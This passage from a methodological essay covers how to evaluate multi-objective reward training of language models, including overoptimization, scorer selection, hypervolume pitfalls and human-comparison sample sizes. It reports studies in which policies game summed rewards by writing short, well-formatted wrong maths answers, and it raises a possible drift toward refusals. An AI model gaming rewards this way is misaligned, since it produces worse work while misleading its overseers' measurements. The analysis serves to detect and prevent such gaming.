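This is a good control for the learning rate, though Bone Soups is also sensitive to the mixture of rewards its experts train on. The Bone Soups paper recommends a mixture setting of 0.6, but the front collapsed at that setting, so the comparison used 0.7.

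Lee and colleagues lowered MAESTRO's KL coefficient and raised its KL target at the same time. Four runs, one for each combination of old and new values, would separate the effects of the two changes.

Optimizing a reward too hard can cause failures other than overoptimization. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward hacking from over-steering, in which the text degenerates and the reward falls too. They tested ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to help choose each token, at four reward strengths (1/β) from 0.5 to 2. As the strength increased, the reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the original model's fell below 40%. Ties count as successes, so two identical policies would score above 50%, which makes this result worse than it sounds.

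Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented the hacking but also lowered the reward score. Readers can see over-steering because it makes a front look worse on the training rewards, whereas reward hacking makes the front look better.

### Selecting on the scorer

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score overstates its quality, even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true quality and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. Choosing checkpoints this way at every weight vector will move the whole front outward without improving any policy.

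Testing on new prompts removes the part of this error that comes from a small test sample, but not the scorer's mistakes, which also affect which checkpoint is chosen. The solution is to use three scorers: one for training, a second for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a third for the reported results.

Merging methods also allow selection, for example when a developer chooses the merging coefficients on validation data, as Rame and colleagues suggest. The reported score shouldn't come from the reward model used to make that choice.

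The extrapolation step that Lee and colleagues left out of Bone Soups is a similar case. The step's validation data overlap with the training prompts but not the test prompts, so the tuning wouldn't directly inflate the test scores. However, it could favour coefficients that suit prompts seen in training, and it gives Bone Soups a tuning step that other methods lack. Lee and colleagues could have kept the full method by tuning the step on fresh prompts with a second scorer.

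For Panacea and MO-ODPO, Lee and colleagues chose settings on a part of the test split held out of the final evaluation. This keeps the prompts separate, but they don't mention using a separate scorer to choose the settings.

### Scorers that disagreed before training

Even without overoptimization, a gain may shrink on a held-out reward model because the two models already ranked responses differently. Wang, Lin and colleagues had Qwen3 write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three public reward models. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and chose the same best response for 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. For UltraRM and Skywork-Llama, the figures were 31.0% and 35.7%.

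Wang, Lin and colleagues' method, which reshapes the reward before using it, beat the unshaped version by 0.06 points when Skywork-Qwen guided the text and UltraRM scored it, and by 0.31 points when UltraRM guided and Skywork-Llama scored. They attribute the difference to greater disagreement between the first pair of reward models. This is plausible, but the two leads aren't directly comparable because they are on different reward models' scales and come from different decoding methods. Dividing each lead by the standard deviation of the original model's scores would have helped with the difference in scale.

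The control is to measure how well the scorers agree on the reference policy's responses, because a disagreement caused by different scoring criteria should already be present before any training.

### Noise and undominated points

Removing dominated points makes a noisy front look better than it is. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) describes three possible mistakes. A good point can look dominated and be removed, a dominated point can look good and stay, and a user can choose the wrong point because its measured scores are too high. The first two don't cancel out, because points are more likely to stay if noise raised their scores.

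*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports simulations in which researchers measured selected points on a noisy front another 100 times each. The new measurements formed a cloud around each point's typical result, and the original front consisted of lucky outliers from these clouds. At higher noise levels, re-evaluating the selected solutions didn't reproduce the front.

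*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) describes a remedy that applies when a test problem's noiseless values are known. Each method selects its points from noisy data, and those points are then scored without noise. Language models have no noiseless scores, but a large set of fresh prompts is a good substitute. An evaluator can use half the prompts to decide which points are undominated, then plot those points using their scores on the other half.

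Testing on fresh prompts doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed used in training. Lee and colleagues ran five seeds, which is enough to judge their main comparisons. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness is 1.1 higher than that of Bone Soups, a lead of about ten times its standard error. On summaries, the lead is well below its standard error, so the two methods are tied. The two areas that Rame and colleagues report for Reddit summaries differ by less than 1%, which is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

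Repeated seeds protect against luck, but not against overoptimization, since all five policies can learn to exploit the same error.

### Weaknesses of hypervolume

A method's hypervolume ranking can depend on which other methods are in the comparison if the lowest scores among all of them determine the reference point, as in the MAESTRO paper. Suppose method A has one policy, at (4, 4), and method B has two, at (1, 6) and (6, 1). The scores on each axis run from 1 to 6, so placing the reference point a tenth of that range below the lowest score puts it at (0.5, 0.5). A then has a hypervolume of 12.25 and B has 5.25. Adding a poor method C, with one policy at (−4, −4), moves the reference point to (−5, −5). A's hypervolume becomes 81 and B's becomes 96, so B now ranks above A although neither method's policies have changed.

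| Methods compared | Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.25 | 5.25 |
| A, B and C | (−5, −5) | 81 | 96 |

Method B now ranks above Method A, although neither has changed. With a distant reference point, hypervolume depends mostly on the highest score on each axis, so fronts with extreme endpoints rank higher. The policies at those endpoints have often moved furthest from the reference policy, where overoptimization is most likely.

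Researchers in evolutionary optimization have studied how to choose the hypervolume reference point for years, including Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*. *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) notes that the choice matters little for some regular fronts with three objectives, but a great deal for irregular ones. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) notes that taking the reference point from the compared algorithms' results can fail when some of them are much worse than others. That paper sets the point by random sampling instead.

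For language models, the reference policy could play the same role. For example, the reference point could be 3 standard deviations below the reference policy's average score on each axis. Adding or removing a method would then not change the hypervolume of any other method. If any policy scored below that point, the evaluator would have to report it separately, because it would add nothing to the hypervolume.

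The number of points also affects hypervolume. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference point at (0, 0), eleven evenly spaced policies have a hypervolume of 0.45, and 101 have 0.495. An adjustable model can produce the extra 90 points without more training, which raises its hypervolume by 10%. All methods should therefore use the same number of weight vectors.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure how well a policy's scores match the weights the user requested. Lee and colleagues report a second measure, the inner product, which multiplies each policy's scores by the weights it was given, sums them, and averages over all the weight vectors. On summaries, MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume but the third-highest inner product. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, at 0.79, and the highest inner product, at 0.67. The inner product needs no reference point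 and includes dominated policies, which a user might still get by requesting those weights. But it adds scores that are on different scales, so neither measure is enough without the plot.

### Failure with valid rewards

Training on several rewards can go wrong even if every reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Each reward was between 0 and 1, and the training signal was their sum. Between training steps 35 and 40, the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, so the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973.

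The proposed explanation has two stages. In the first, summing the rewards hides which one a response earned, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format. In the second, the policy learns the easier rewards first and writes fewer correct solutions, which leaves fewer correct examples for training to reinforce.

Their remedy, AMRP, changes the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving, and less if it is already high and stable. The table shows averages over three maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

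| Policy | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Ranking by the last column would put the policy trained with fixed weights first, even though it is much worse at maths than the original model. Fixed weights don't always lower accuracy, since they raised that of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 8.49 to 15.87, compared with 18.60 for AMRP.

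Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this kind of failure must happen in a simple model. A policy chooses mainly between two actions, which in maths are giving a short guess and writing a careful solution. (A third action earns nothing, and training soon eliminates it.) One reward is for being correct and the other is for being short, and each is 0 or 1.

- The short guess is always short, and it is correct with probability η.
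- The careful solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it is long, and it is then correct with probability ρ.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the averages are:

| Action | Correct | Short | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Careful solution | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The short guess wins because the brevity reward is certain and the correctness reward isn't. When the two rewards are added, the guess leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. The theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the rewards, provided that earning a reward never lowers the total and earning one is better than earning none. It concerns GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under GRPO's average update, the probability of the short guess approaches 1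 from any starting point, even if the policy initially prefers careful solutions.

The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which can make a large difference. Under the standard objective with coefficient β, the ratio of short guesses to careful solutions would grow by a factor of e^(0.09/β). If the model starts with one guess for every nine solutions, it would end with about 1.6 guesses for every nine solutions at β = 0.2, but about 900 guesses for every solution at β = 0.01.

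In experiments with Qwen3-4B, any response under 200 tokens received the brevity reward. The measure of correctness was pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
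| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 |

The gated rule gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one, so brevity counts only if the answer is correct. Li, Woo and colleagues adapted the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues and the image-generation method of Ba and colleagues to this setting, and both failed about as badly as equal weights.

Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't help because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a hard problem gets eight wrong answers, four of them short. The short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.05 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.05, which turns these rewards into +1 and −1, the same values a weight of 0.5 would give.

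A held-out scorer wouldn't detect this failure, because the answers really are short and another measure of length would confirm the whole gain. A plot with one axis for each reward does show it, but only if it includes the correctness endpoint, since the equal-weight policy sits far below that endpoint. Compared with the base model alone, the equal-weight policy looks better on both axes, with a higher pass@4 and much shorter answers.

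Harmlessness may be the easier reward to earn in assistant training, since a refusal earns it on almost any harmful prompt. The middle of a front could then shift toward refusals even with perfect reward models. Someone who saw both scores could ask for more helpfulness, but they couldn't see the shift from a summed score. The gated rule doesn't directly solve this problem because it assumes one objective has priority, and users disagree about which one should.

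### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these controls for two objectives.

1. Before training, choose the weight vectors, prompts, scorers and hypervolume reference point. Measure how well the scorers agree on the reference policy's responses.
2. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, and use a scorer for tuning that will not appear in the results. Then train each method with at least three seeds.
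3. For each weight vector, save responses at about five stages, such as when the KL divergence first reaches 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. For merging methods, merge experts from the same stage.
4. Score all the responses with the training reward models and the held-out ones. Have a language model judge rate a sample on each objective separately, with the two responses in both orders.
5. Plot a front for every scorer and stage, with one axis for each objective and the dominated points included. Also plot the gap between training and held-out gains against KL divergence.
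6. Report the retained gain, the share of the training score's improvement that remains under the other scorer, at both endpoints and in the middle.
7. Have people compare the methods' responses at three weights: the two endpoints and the midpoint. Ask about each objective separately.

A growing gap in step 5 doesn't prove overoptimization. In the Gaussian model, an endpoint's training gain is √(2·KL) standard deviations, and its held-out gain is the training gain times the correlation between the scorers. With a correlation of 0.6, the gap grows from 0.8 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2 to 1.6 at a KL divergence of 8, but the held-out gain is 60% of the training gain both times. A held-out gain below the model's prediction is the warning sign, especially if the gain starts to decline.

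### How many human comparisons?

To detect a true win rate of p against 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is approximately

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 780. For 60%, n is about 190. Each combination of weight and objective needs its own n comparisons, so testing two objectives at three weights takes about 4,700 comparisons to detect a 55% win rate, or about 1,150 to detect 60%.

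If quality is normally distributed with the same spread for both methods, a 55% win rate means a lead of only 0.18 standard deviations, and 60% means 0.36. Detecting the smaller lead is worthwhile only if users would notice it.

Several factors increase the number of comparisons needed. If people call a fifth of the pairs ties and the evaluator drops them, 780 usable comparisons require about 980 pairs. Three people rating the same pair provide less information than three people rating different pairs. Running six tests at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Dividing the significance level by six corrects for this, but detecting a 55% win rate then requires about 1,200 comparisons per test.

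Comparing two methods shows which is better, but not how much either has improved on the reference policy. Measuring that improvement directly can take fewer comparisons. A policy that is a full standard deviation better than the reference policy should win 76% of comparisons with it, and fewer than 30 comparisons are enough to detect this. About 200 would estimate the gain to within roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is precise enough for a rough estimate of retained gain.

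### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All scorers show gains, and the retained gain stays close to the scorers' initial correlation | Real improvement, or an error that all the scorers share |
| The retained gain is low from the first stage but stays steady | The scorers disagreed before training |
| The training score rises while the held-out score levels off or falls | Overoptimization of the training reward model |
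| Both reward models' scores rise, but people prefer responses from an earlier stage | Overoptimization of errors that the reward models share |
| Every score falls | Over-steering or unstable training |
| The weighted sum rises, but accurate measures show one objective collapsing | The easier reward has crowded out the other |
| One method's lead disappears at equal KL divergence | The methods optimized by different amounts |
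| The lead disappears on fresh prompts or new seeds | Selection or chance |

More than one of these can happen on the same front. For example, the harmlessness endpoint might be overoptimized while the midpoint is not, which is why the protocol reports the retained gain at three points on the front.

When human raters find no difference between two methods, the result is informative only if the sample was large enough. With 190 comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so one method could still be slightly better. With 780 comparisons, the margin is 3.5 points.

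The human comparisons will probably cost the most. At two minutes each, 4,700 comparisons take about 157 hours for a single pair of methods, and 1,150 take 38 hours. Training time varies widely by method. Based on Lee and colleagues' figures, three seeds of MAESTRO would take about 27 GPU hours and three of Rewarded Soups about 56, but three full sets of MORLHF policies would take 306.

Scoring takes little compute by comparison. With eleven weight vectors, five stages, three seeds and 1,000 prompts, each method produces 165,000 responses. Scoring each response with two reward models used in training and two held out gives 660,000 scores, which is manageable for models the size of GPT-2-large. A judge that rates responses to 300 prompts at three weight vectors and five stages, for two objectives and in both orders, needs 18,000 calls per method.

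A team without the resources to do all this could save responses from one seed at the two endpoints and the midpoint, then score them with one held-out model per objective. This requires no extra training and would reveal a held-out score that peaks and falls. It would miss errors that the reward models share, and it wouldn't be enough to rank two methods that perform similarly.
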